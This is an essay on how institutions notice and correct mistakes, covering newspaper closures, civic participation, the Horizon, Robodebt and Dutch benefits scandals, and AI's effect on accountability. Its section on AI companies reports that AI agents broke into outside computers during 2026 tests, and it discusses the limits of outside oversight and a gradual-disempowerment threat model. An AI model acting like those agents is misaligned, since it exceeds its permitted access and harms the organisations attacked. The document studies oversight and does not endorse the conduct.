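"Closure" is a loose term in this research. Of the 296 papers that dropped out of the data, 152 had cut back to fewer than four issues a week and 59 had merged with another paper. Leaving out the papers that cut back did not significantly change the main results.

### Factories without a local paper

Companies also seem to have behaved worse after local newspapers closed. *When the local newspaper leaves town*, by Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, counted only newspapers that shut down completely, which left 33 closures between 2003 and 2015. It followed the plants, shops and warehouses of publicly traded companies for three years before and after each closure. Violations of federal rules rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, compared with similar sites elsewhere. More than half of the violations in the data concerned workplace safety, and the rest ranged from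 pollution to fraud against the government.

Both percentages are rough, but the direction of the change is more reliable. The average site had a violation only about once every six years, so most of the numbers are zero, which makes percentage changes hard to define.

Heese and colleagues could count only the violations that regulators caught, so a rise might mean that regulators were looking harder. But they found no significant change in workplace safety inspections after a newspaper closed. They also looked at 862 sites in a federal register of toxic chemical releases and found that releases rose by about 18%. This is useful evidence because companies have to report their releases whether or not an inspector visits.

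The increase in misconduct was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper, and among large companies and those that local papers had covered most. A local recession would probably have affected obscure companies too, so this pattern makes it more likely that the loss of press attention caused the increase.

A local paper can make factory managers more careful, though, and still be too timid to cover the most important story in town. Heese and colleagues cite research showing that papers wrote more favourably about local companies, which bought advertisements from them. Gao and colleagues describe a case in which local media played down the release of a toxic chemical by DuPont, by far the area's largest employer.

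### Do corruption charges measure corruption?

In *No News is Bad News* (2023), Matherly and Greenwood examined the closure of 65 major daily newspapers between 1996 and 2018. In the federal court districts that lost one, corruption charges rose by 6.8% and the number of cases by 7.3%, compared with other districts. They found a similar pattern in Brazil, though with weaker statistical evidence.

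The number of charges depends on how much corruption there is and on how much of it prosecutors find:

charges = corrupt acts × share that leads to a charge.

Closing a newspaper could change both the amount of corruption and the share of it that leads to a charge. If prosecutors lost some of their leads and that share fell by a tenth, corruption would have to rise by about 19% to produce 6.8% more charges. If prosecutors became more active and the share rose by 6.8%, charges would increase by the same amount without any rise in corruption.

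Matherly and Greenwood found several reasons to doubt that prosecutors simply became more active. Drug charges didn't rise in the same districts. Penalties for corruption stayed about the same, so prosecutors probably hadn't turned to less serious cases. Current and former prosecutors told them that most corruption cases came from the FBI and other agencies and were always a high priority.

In a 2025 CJR article about the research, *When Local Newspapers Die, Corruption Festers*, Greenwood reports that prosecutors offered more plea deals after a newspaper closed. Because plea deals save time, prosecutors may have been able to bring more cases even if corruption had not increased.

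The early rise in charges is also hard to explain by new corruption. Charges were already clearly higher two years after a newspaper closed, but in a sample of about 1,400 cases, the crimes had begun roughly nine years before the charges, on average. Most of the people charged in those first two years had therefore probably started while the newspaper was still publishing. New corruption could more easily explain the later increase. Charges kept climbing and were about 18% higher ten or more years after a closure, although that estimate rests on fewer districts.

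The researchers also couldn't find out how newspapers restrained officials. Greenwood writes that corruption cases had no meaningful connection with the number of freedom of information requests or articles about officials. Officials may have behaved because they believed a reporter might be looking, even if reporters seldom were, but the researchers couldn't test this well with their data. Districts that gained online nonprofit newsrooms or local news sites had no fewer corruption cases than before.

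Corruption probably rose, but these figures can't show by how much. The evidence on bonds and toxic releases is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a prosecutor's decision.

### 238 counties

The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that 238 US counties, about one in thirteen, have no locally based source of news. The figure comes from the annual count by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. It rose by 26 in a year, the largest increase in at least five years. Twenty years ago it was about 150 (Medill, 2025).

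Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed. Medill counted 75 new outlets over the past year, most of them probably digital. The closures left a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois with almost no local journalism. The nearest regional paper, the Southern Illinoisan, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

Multiplying 238 by $650,000 would be a mistake. Gao and colleagues studied daily papers and excluded counties that had none during the study period. Matherly and Greenwood chose large dailies because small papers rarely have the money to investigate anything. Most recent closures, however, have been of small papers. A weekly with one reporter may have deterred very little, or that reporter may have been the only outsider who came to council meetings. Nobody has measured which is more common.

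### Can residents do a reporter's job?

These studies measure the loss of reporters, not the withdrawal of residents, though residents' withdrawal may have caused some of the harm. Gao and colleagues cite research finding that after the Cincinnati Post closed in 2007, turnout and campaign spending fell in the areas that had relied on it most. If people stop voting because they no longer know who is running, a study of newspaper closures will combine the effects of having fewer reporters and fewer voters.

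Social ties among residents may partly make up for the loss of local newspapers. *The Crisis in Local Newspapers and Organizational Wrongdoing* compares American metropolitan areas between 2007 and 2015. Areas with fewer local newspapers had more wrongdoing by organisations, but only where residents were poorly connected with one another.

Social connections made this difference only for wrongdoing inside an organisation, which the public can't easily see. This is possibly because employees know about such wrongdoing and talk to their neighbours, while people can notice a polluted river without being told. But well-connected places may also differ in other ways, such as being more stable, so social connections may not explain all of the difference.

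### The Italian evidence

The best-known evidence that participation improves government comes from Italy, which created most of its regional governments in 1970 with nearly the same structure and powers. Putnam and two colleagues followed them for about twenty years and, in *Making Democracy Work* (1993), graded each one on twelve measures, including whether it passed its budget on time, how many day-care centres it opened and how well its officials answered enquiries from the public.

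Putnam then compared the grades with an index of how civic each region was. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. Civic life predicted good government better than wealth did. Governments in the north and centre, where people joined more clubs, did much better than those in the south.

The index also included newspaper readership, so the comparison can't separate regions where people joined things from regions where they were well informed. It also covers only twenty regions, which differ in many ways that go back centuries. Putnam traced the gap to the Middle Ages. If he was right, the clubs of the 1970s may have resulted from whatever made some regions easier to govern.

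*Social Capital and Political Accountability* (Nannicini, Stella and colleagues, 2012) tested a more specific claim, that voters in places with more social capital are more likely to punish politicians who misbehave. It measured social capital by blood donations, which are anonymous and unpaid in Italy. Because donations have nothing to do with politics, they are a fairly clean measure of people's willingness to help strangers. They don't measure participation, but the results held with other indicators, including the number of nonprofit organisations and turnout.

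Until 1993, Italian prosecutors needed parliament's permission to pursue a case against one of its members. Their requests were public and usually got a lot of press attention. In a sample from the parliaments elected from 1948 to 1987, 23% of members of the lower house had faced at least one request. Voters could support particular candidates on a party's list, so Nannicini and colleagues could see how many personal votes each member lost.

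In districts with above-average social capital, a member who faced a request lost about 9% of those votes, and about 21% if the alleged crime was serious, such as corruption or violence. In the other districts, a request made no difference.

Italy changed its voting system and abolished the immunity in 1993, so for later years Nannicini and colleagues looked at members who skipped parliamentary votes without a good reason. Among members elected to represent a single district, a large increase in these absences (one standard deviation) cut the chance of re-election by about 12 percentage points where social capital was high, but didn't reduce it elsewhere.

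They explain the difference with a model in which some voters, whom they call civic, judge politicians by how well the whole country is doing, while others care only about what their own region gets. Suppose a country has 12 regions with 100 voters each, so a politician needs about 600 votes. If nobody is civic, a corrupt politician can win by pleasing six regions. If 25 voters in each region are civic and refuse to support the politician, only 75 votes are available in each, and the politician has to please eight regions. In general, if there are *N* regions and civic voters are a share σ of the population, the number of regions the politician needs is

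*M* = *N* / (2(1 − σ)).

This holds while civic voters are a minority, because once they are a majority nobody can win without them. The other regions compete to be favoured, so they accept bad government for fear of getting nothing. The more regions a politician needs, the harder it is to play them off against one another, and the less the politician can take.

Members from places with more social capital also got into trouble with prosecutors less often, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for newspaper circulation. Perhaps informed voters kept politicians honest, or perhaps reading a newspaper is just another sign of being civic. The finding about punishment at the polls held after the same adjustment.

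It also shows that news isn't enough for institutions to correct themselves. Prosecutors' requests were public all over Italy, but voters acted on them only in some places. Elsewhere, institutions noticed and reported problems, the first two steps of self-correction, but voters didn't compel a correction.

Evidence from Brazil suggests that news coverage matters too. Nannicini and colleagues cite the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, who studied audits of local governments that federal authorities chose by lottery. Mayors whose audits revealed corruption were less likely to win re-election, and the effect was larger in towns with a local radio station. The audits would probably have achieved less if broadcasters had not reported the findings or voters had not acted on them.

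### Clubs that helped the Nazis

A rich civic life can also help people destroy the institutions that protect them. For *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2013) collected data on clubs and societies in 229 German towns and cities between the world wars. Where the number of associations for a town's size was one standard deviation higher, people joined the Nazi Party at least 15% faster. The party also did better in elections where more people joined it.

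Choirs, chess clubs and animal breeders' groups predicted faster growth in Nazi Party membership, as veterans' associations did, so nationalist and military clubs don't fully explain the pattern. People in a choir know and trust one another, which helps a party recruiter as much as it helps someone handing out water tests. A club didn't have to favour the Nazis to help them recruit, because one enthusiastic member could speak to all the others.

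The link between clubs and Nazi recruitment didn't appear in German federal states with more stable governments. Satyanath and colleagues conclude that the effect of social capital depended on politics. This gives strong reason to doubt that civic life will rescue failing institutions, because the clubs helped the Nazis most where government was already weak and people most needed a way to correct it.

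### Meetings that served the chief

In Sierra Leone, chiefs seem to have used civic life to protect themselves. Daron Acemoglu, Tristan Reed and James Robinson studied the country's chiefdoms in *Chiefs* (2014). Each chiefdom has a paramount chief, who must come from one of the families that British colonial authorities recognised as ruling families. Chiefs face far less competition in chiefdoms with only one or two such families than in those with many.

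Chiefdoms with fewer ruling families were worse off, which is consistent with chiefs governing badly when they have few rivals. But people in those chiefdoms expressed more respect for their chiefs and were more active in community life. A researcher who counted only meetings and memberships could have mistaken some badly governed chiefdoms for healthy ones.

Acemoglu and his colleagues think that chiefs with few rivals had taken control of local organisations and used them to manage people. Chiefs have a large say over who can use land, so a farmer has good reason to attend the chief's meetings and say that things are going well. Such meetings may still get a road repaired, but they are unlikely to reveal that the chief is the problem.

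Competition among families improved government even though people participated less. This weakens any argument that relies on counting participants, including part of Putnam's. It doesn't show that participation made the chiefs worse, since powerful chiefs more likely produced organisations that were busy but obedient.

### Who comes to planning meetings?

Participation can also mislead officials in a well-run democracy where nobody controls the meeting. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns in eastern Massachusetts and matched the speakers to voter records. The speakers were older than other voters and more likely to be men, homeowners and longtime residents.

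Most of them opposed new housing, and only about 15% spoke in favour of it. Voters as a whole seem to have been more supportive. In 2010, a majority in Massachusetts voted to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable homes over local objections.

The residents who spoke may have been right. Someone who has lived beside a field for thirty years may know that it floods when a developer doesn't. Residents at such meetings are well placed to find faults in a proposed building, but the harm of not building homes is easily missed, because the people who would have lived in them are in another town and don't know about the meeting.

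Officials who listen to everyone in the room may therefore make housing scarcer while believing they are doing what the public wants. Anzia found something similar in school elections, where a small group with a lot at stake gained when most people stayed home. Persuading more people to attend would help only if the newcomers differed from those already there.

### When participation corrects mistakes

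Italian voters and people in Sierra Leone's chiefdoms both took part in public life, but only the Italians could easily replace the person in charge. The Italians also had information from prosecutors and newspapers that politicians didn't control. Participation probably does most to correct mistakes when people have both independent information and an easy way to replace their leaders. When people have neither, officials can use participation to make their decisions look popular.

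Massachusetts residents have both, and the planning meetings still give a distorted picture. It also matters whether the people being harmed take part, or whether those who do are willing to act for them. In Nannicini and colleagues' study, civic voters punished corrupt politicians even when their own region stood to gain from those politicians. Homeowners at a planning meeting would similarly have to put other people's interests ahead of their own, and most don't.

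German clubs are harder to fit into this account, because their members had elections and a free press for most of the period. But the places where clubs helped the Nazis most lacked a stable government. Courts, constitutions and dependable officials can stop an organised group from using a temporary advantage to end everyone else's ability to object, which participation alone can't easily do.

The harm from a fall in participation therefore depends on what people have stopped doing. A government loses very little ability to correct itself when farmers stop going to meetings where they can only praise the chief. But if a county has no newspaper and the last few residents who read the budget stop going to council meetings, officials may be the only people left who know how the money was spent.

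## Who noticed when automated systems went wrong, and how were they corrected?

When a computer keeps the accounts, even the officials in charge may not know whether the figures are right. Three scandals are the closest precedents for correcting a misaligned automated system: the British Post Office's Horizon software, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. In each country, officials demanded money from people who didn't owe it and defended the system for years. None of the three used anything like a modern AI model. Horizon was accounting software, Robodebt depended on simple division, and the Dutch tax authority combined very harsh rules with a model that picked out people to check.

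### Horizon: losses that existed only on screen

Most British post offices are small businesses run by postmasters under contract. A postmaster would count the cash in the branch and compare it with the total on Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. If Horizon's total was £2,000 higher, the Post Office treated the £2,000 as missing and held the postmaster liable.

According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), Post Office branches began using the Horizon software in about September 1999, and some employees of its supplier, Fujitsu, already knew that bugs could make it show false losses. Postmasters began complaining almost at once. The Post Office kept insisting that the figures were right, although often no money had gone missing. Between 2000 and 2013 it used those figures to prosecute postmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting.

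English law made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless the defendant had evidence that it didn't. This presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts the machine. But to challenge it, a postmaster would have needed records of Horizon's faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

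Many defendants never challenged the evidence in front of a jury. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. By the Inquiry's rough estimate, only about 7.5% of the people prosecuted were acquitted.

Postmasters worked in separate branches, and many later testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble. The bugs appeared only from time to time, so this was hard to disprove. In May 2009 Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven postmasters who blamed Horizon. Later that year, about ten years after the first complaints, postmasters led by Alan Bates formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance.

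The alliance took another seven years to prepare a group lawsuit, which about 555 people joined. In two judgments in 2019, the High Court accepted their main arguments, including that Horizon had produced false losses. But Hyde (2026) notes in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* that much of the money from the case went to legal costs and the investors who had funded it.

The judgments didn't clear the people with convictions, who had to appeal one by one. By the start of 2024, courts had overturned only about a tenth of more than 900 convictions. In the first week of January, ITV broadcast a drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. Newspapers had already reported nearly all the facts in it, but the public anger was enormous, and within days the government promised a law to quash the convictions all at once. Parliament passed it in May. The law probably cleared a few people who really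 had stolen money, a risk that ministers accepted in order to act quickly.

Television, which had kept some Americans away from the polls, helped force a correction in Britain. That correction is still incomplete, because the 2024 law left out cases brought by the government's benefits department, which prosecuted about 100 postmasters. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes slow progress in reviewing those cases.

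### Robodebt: how an average creates a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. To check old claims properly, staff had to find out what people had earned in particular fortnights, which took a long time. Robodebt replaced much of this work with an average. The government took the total earnings that employers had reported to the tax office, spread them evenly over the period of employment, and compared the result with what the person had declared while on benefits.

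Suppose a student earns $26,000 between July and December, then stops working and claims a benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Her employer's record gives only the total for the financial year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400 a fortnight (a made-up rule, for simplicity), the system finds an overpayment in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits, and the bill is

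13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $400) = $3,900.

The true debt is zero. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. But people tend to claim benefits when they are earning least, so a yearly average will usually overstate what they earned while claiming.

Deanna Amato, a former student who had worked in a café, was sent a bill of this kind. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) sets out the calculation. Officials divided her earnings of $24,811 by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave $949.05 a fortnight. They then claimed she owed $2,924.28 for a few months in 2012, plus a penalty. The letters went to an address she had left in 2014. The government took her tax refund of $1,709.87, and she found out about the debt from her accountant.

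When Amato telephoned to ask about the debt, an officer rechecked it, found a mistake in the dates and reduced it to $2,504.42, but still used the average to calculate it. The department asked her employer and her bank what she had earned only after she sued. It then found that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $486.64 across two others.

Government lawyers spotted the problem before Robodebt existed. In 2014 they advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income, according to *Justice for Robodebt*, a speech by a barrister who assisted the royal commission on the scheme (Greggery, 2023). But the proposal that went to ministers in 2015 stated that no change in the law was necessary.

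Australians noticed problems with the robodebt scheme, reported them and started to organise within months of its expansion. The scheme grew quickly after pilots in 2015, and just before Christmas 2016 the government was sending out more than 20,000 debt notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal. On December 26, people began sharing their cases on Twitter under the hashtag #NotMyDebt. The Conversation's *The rise of robodebt* describes how a small group of volunteers spent the following months collecting stories and evidence on a website. Andrew Wilkie, a member of parliament, recalls in *Royal commission blows lid on robodebt* (2023) that he had also heard from distressed constituents and raised the alarm with ministers and the Ombudsman that year.

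Yet the scheme lasted almost three more years. An employee who knew how it worked told the head of her department that a message to staff about it was misleading, and got practically no response. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry in January 2017, but officials misdirected it, and ministers then used its report to defend the scheme. A Senate committee recommended a pause in June 2017. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, many tribunal rulings also rejected income averaging. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the government kept using averaging for everyone else.

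Court cases run by Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, finally forced the government to act. Its first client, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019. The department recalculated the debt and reduced what remained to zero, and the two sides then argued over whether the court still had any reason to rule. A second client, Amato, filed her case in June. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) records that the policy of relying on averaging alone ended on November 19, about a week after Amato's lawyers filed their arguments, and that the government conceded her case on November 25.

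The government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The judge thought the government had more likely blundered than conspired. The royal commission, which could compel witnesses to testify and obtained more than 900,000 documents, later found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported that two of the six people investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of the two had deliberately misled the Ombudsman, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

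Power to Persuade's *Victims now know they were right about robodebt all along* treats Robodebt as a warning against believing that institutions naturally correct themselves. That is fair, but to win, the volunteers and claimants also needed two institutions: a court that could rule against the government and a legal service that used public money to sue it.

### The Dutch parents

The Dutch tax authority can reclaim childcare allowance from parents who turn out not to qualify. According to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), from 2012 the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a form wrongly or paid less than their own share of the costs.

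Under an approach known as "all or nothing", a family that paid slightly less than its share of childcare costs could lose the whole allowance. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the state pays 90% of it, but the parents pay only €900 of their €1,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, they would keep 90% of the €9,900 that they and the state actually spent, and repay €90. Under "all or nothing", they would repay €9,000. If officials also accused the parents of malice or gross negligence, the parents couldn't arrange to repay in instalments.

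The tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and an applicant's nationality affected the score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but received no explanation of the scores. Separately from the model, investigators pursued whole groups of parents, knowing that some of them had probably obeyed the law.

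*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, traces early warnings. In 2010–11, members of parliament took up the case of parents at one childcare agency. In August 2013, officials at the social affairs ministry warned that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who hadn't understood the rules. The minister received more letters over the following months.

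Parents lost their allowance without learning why, so each could hardly tell whether the cause was a personal mistake or a policy. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, could more easily see a pattern because customers of her husband's childminding agency were losing their allowances at the same time. She took up their cases, and in August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised how the tax authority had treated several hundred families. Officials regarded this as an isolated case they had already resolved.

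Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL kept investigating, as did two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. Parliament had trouble finding out what was happening because ministers repeatedly gave it information that was late, incomplete or wrong. Until October 2019, administrative judges made things worse by upholding the "all or nothing" approach and applying it more strictly than the law required.

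In November 2019 an official advisory committee found that the Dutch tax authority had shown institutional bias. The government resigned in January 2021 over the child benefits scandal, in which it had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, according to DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). Leijten, an MP who had campaigned for the parents, sat on the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, so its tone calls for some caution. But the inquiry questioned witnesses under oath, and its harshest criticism included parliament, which had passed the inflexible law.

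According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), a later inquiry found that another cause was that people who struggled with forms had fewer places to get help as services moved online and budgets shrank. A clerk at a counter might have prevented some of the mistakes that the tax authority punished, and noticed that many honest people were making them.

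### Where correction stalled

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1999 | 2015 | About 2012 |
| First known complaint | Almost at once | By late 2016 | By 2013; a similar case in 2010–11 |
| Official acceptance of the fault | December 2019, in court | November 2019 | November 2019 |
| People harmed | About 10,000 eligible for compensation by 2025 | About 433,000 | At least 10,000 |
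| Main delay | Being believed, then organising | Compelling a change | Being believed, then compelling a change |

An official finding against Horizon came about twenty years after the first complaints. The gap was three years for Robodebt and at least six in the Netherlands. All three cases ended within weeks of one another by coincidence.

Affected people noticed early in all three cases, but they usually weren't the first to know. Fujitsu employees knew about the bugs before branches had the software, and government lawyers had warned against averaging before Robodebt began. The affected people mainly added persistence, because a postmaster facing bankruptcy could not raise a problem and then move on to other work, as an employee could.

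Robodebt's victims probably found one another faster than Horizon's because so many received similar letters in the same month and could search for a hashtag. Horizon's faults hit scattered branches over many years, and postmasters who admitted to a shortfall risked prison. But the Australian government ignored a well-organised and well-informed campaign against Robodebt until it faced a court challenge. In the Netherlands, a court challenge would not have been enough, because the courts contributed to the problem until 2019.

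Officials could reasonably doubt any single complaint, since some people do steal from post offices or claim benefits they aren't entitled to. It therefore matters how much work it takes to check one. Once Amato had sued, the department took about six weeks to request her records and work out the correct amount. It could have checked a random sample of a few hundred debts the same way in 2016, and would very likely have discovered that the method was unreliable.

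### The scandals nobody uncovered

These cases came to light because people noticed and kept complaining, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. Suppose the people affected notice the fault early in 50 of 100 faulty systems. If 40% of those 50 become public scandals, but only 4% of the other 50 do, there will be 20 scandals in which people noticed early and two in which they didn't. Someone who studied only the scandals would conclude that people notice early 91% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

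Even the known cases include some evidence of harm that went unnoticed. Amato did not know she had been underpaid until the government recalculated her benefits for a lawsuit seven years later. About 381,000 Australians had paid back some or all of an unlawful debt, and many may have assumed the government was right. The 555 people who sued the Post Office were only about one in eighteen of those later eligible for compensation, a group that included people with shortfalls of perhaps tens of pounds.

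Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch benefits system all sent people bills or accusations that were hard to overlook. But a Dutch parent who received a demand for €9,000 couldn't see that a neighbour with a different passport had a lower risk score. Discovering that kind of unfairness requires comparing many people's records, which only the tax authority or an official investigator could do. The lesson that victims notice early therefore applies mainly to harms they can see without such a comparison.

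The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, let independent experts examine the algorithms, and give people a clear way to have decisions reviewed. It also suggested a public body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness. These measures would help most where a single program makes the decision. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, consider a welfare system in which several AI systems interact and end up implicitly scoring citizens. Inspecting each program separately might not reveal the scoring.

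### Who can look inside an AI company?

In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into outside organisations' computers during tests at several leading AI companies. The companies hold most of the records that could explain why. Anthropic investigated its own models and judged their behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Outside the companies, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined a break-in by OpenAI's agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and British government testers reported a further incident.

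This is oversight by police patrol, except that the company usually decides how much the patrol may see. METR can't compel a company to hand over records. When Anthropic gave it internal data for a separate study of how fast AI research was speeding up, METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR explained in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic made the redactions because the evidence could help other developers go faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers can't check it. METR has shown some independence by publicly criticising an earlier Anthropic report for understating the speed-up.

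Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, and their effect will depend largely on whether auditors can publish findings their clients dislike. Access alone won't guarantee an accurate report, since the Australian Ombudsman was misled despite having legal powers.

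California sued OpenAI on November 16, arguing that the break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). In a lawsuit like this, a court can order the company to produce documents. Californians elect their attorney general, so they have some indirect influence over such cases. European regulators gained powers in August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers, although some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers the tests in which the break-ins happened.

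Members of the public can do less on their own. A postmaster could compare Horizon's total with the cash in the drawer, and Amato's old payslips would have disproved her debt. People outside an AI company have nothing similar to compare with its account of a test. A 2025 California law required the state to set up a way for the public and developers to report serious AI safety incidents. But residents can report only what they know about, and most learned of the 2026 break-ins from announcements and news reports after the tests were over.

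## How could AI weaken the capacity to notice and correct?

Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch benefits system each automated part of one organisation's work. The people they harmed could still turn to judges, journalists and members of parliament who did their own thinking. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if AI took over human work in nearly all of these institutions. It argues that people could permanently lose the ability to correct their institutions, even if each AI system did what its owner asked and none tried to seize power.

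### Why institutions serve people

Governments and markets serve people partly because people tell them what to do, by voting, protesting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has made up about 60% of national output for more than a century. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend, and they pay those wages because they need people's work.

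States need people too. A government that depends on skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will turn up and follow orders, and has to worry that they won't. Kulveit and colleagues think that needing people may do more than elections to keep governments in line. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

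Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the work they would otherwise move to. Competition could push people out of this work without anyone planning it. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and an army that waits for human analysts may lose to a faster one.

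Once institutions need people less, voting and striking could also achieve less. A strike has little force if software can do the strikers' work. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, and voters would struggle to follow or criticise the result.

Attempts to fix one of these problems could worsen another. Suppose people lose their wages and the state supports them by taxing AI companies. This would meet their basic needs, but they would depend on the state for their income, and it would no longer rely on their taxes. Companies could also use their growing profits to lobby against limits on AI, and weaker limits would increase those profits further.

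This argument is a chain of reasoning, with no statistical test or timetable. It is well established that institutions depend on people's work and taxes. There is much less evidence that a government will treat people worse when it needs them less, and the best place to look for that evidence is in countries that depend on oil revenue.

### What oil money does to governments

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from something like oil rather than from taxing its citizens. In theory, people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say, and the government can use the oil money to keep powerful families and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect.

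Scholars disagree about whether oil does this. Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time and found that dependence on natural resources neither undermined democracy nor kept dictators in power. The version published in 2011 explains that comparing different countries can mislead because a country might have lasting features, such as a weak legal system, that leave it both reliant on oil and undemocratic.

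Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data, which go back to 1800. For most of that time there was hardly any oil money to study. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person per year until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments took over the oilfields. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

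Andersen and Ross therefore let the effect of oil change around 1980. In simplified form, one of their models was

democracy score = country's usual level + *b* × oil income + *c* × oil income × after 1980 + other factors,

where "after 1980" is 1 for later years and 0 for earlier ones. The effect of oil is *b* before the change and *b* + *c* after it. Haber and Menaldo had in effect assumed that *c* was zero, but it turned out to be clearly negative. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Oil producers had become somewhat more democratic too, which is why comparing them only with their own past made oil look harmless.

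The size of the effect is uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Ross's (2013) review of the wider research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

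Andersen and Ross also note that other studies find oil stops dictatorships from becoming democratic but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. Canada and the United States have produced a lot of oil since at least 1960 and still hold competitive elections. So the oil evidence gives much more support to the fear that AI will entrench dictators than to the fear that it will weaken democracies.

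AI may reduce governments' dependence on their citizens more than oil has, because an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, and AI might replace many of them. It also mattered who received the oil money, since oil had little visible effect on democracy while foreign companies kept much of the profit. If AI companies keep most of their profit, governments may come to depend on those companies rather than become independent of their citizens.

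### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes by a sceptic, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and computers, so the income would go to them. Governments could take more than half of AI earnings in tax. The few dozen people running the leading countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose it. The author guesses that all humans losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

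However, legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Yet British kings didn't gradually lose their power without noticing. One was executed after losing a civil war, and another was overthrown. If that history is a guide, powerful people will notice that they are losing control and fight to keep it.

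Who ends up with the power makes little difference to self-correction. A town with unsafe water is no better off if a few rich owners ignore the problem than if machines do. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, thinks that without stronger competition policy and changes to political institutions, AI could produce far greater inequality than any in the past. There are also at least six ways people could lose much of their ability to notice and correct mistakes well before power changed hands permanently.

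### Less time with other people

Few people have friends with limitless patience and affection, but AI companies can sell an imitation of both at any hour. Kulveit and colleagues note that more people are describing AI models as close friends. People who spend an evening with an AI companion aren't spending it at the residents' association. Similarly, Indonesian villages with more television channels had fewer community groups.

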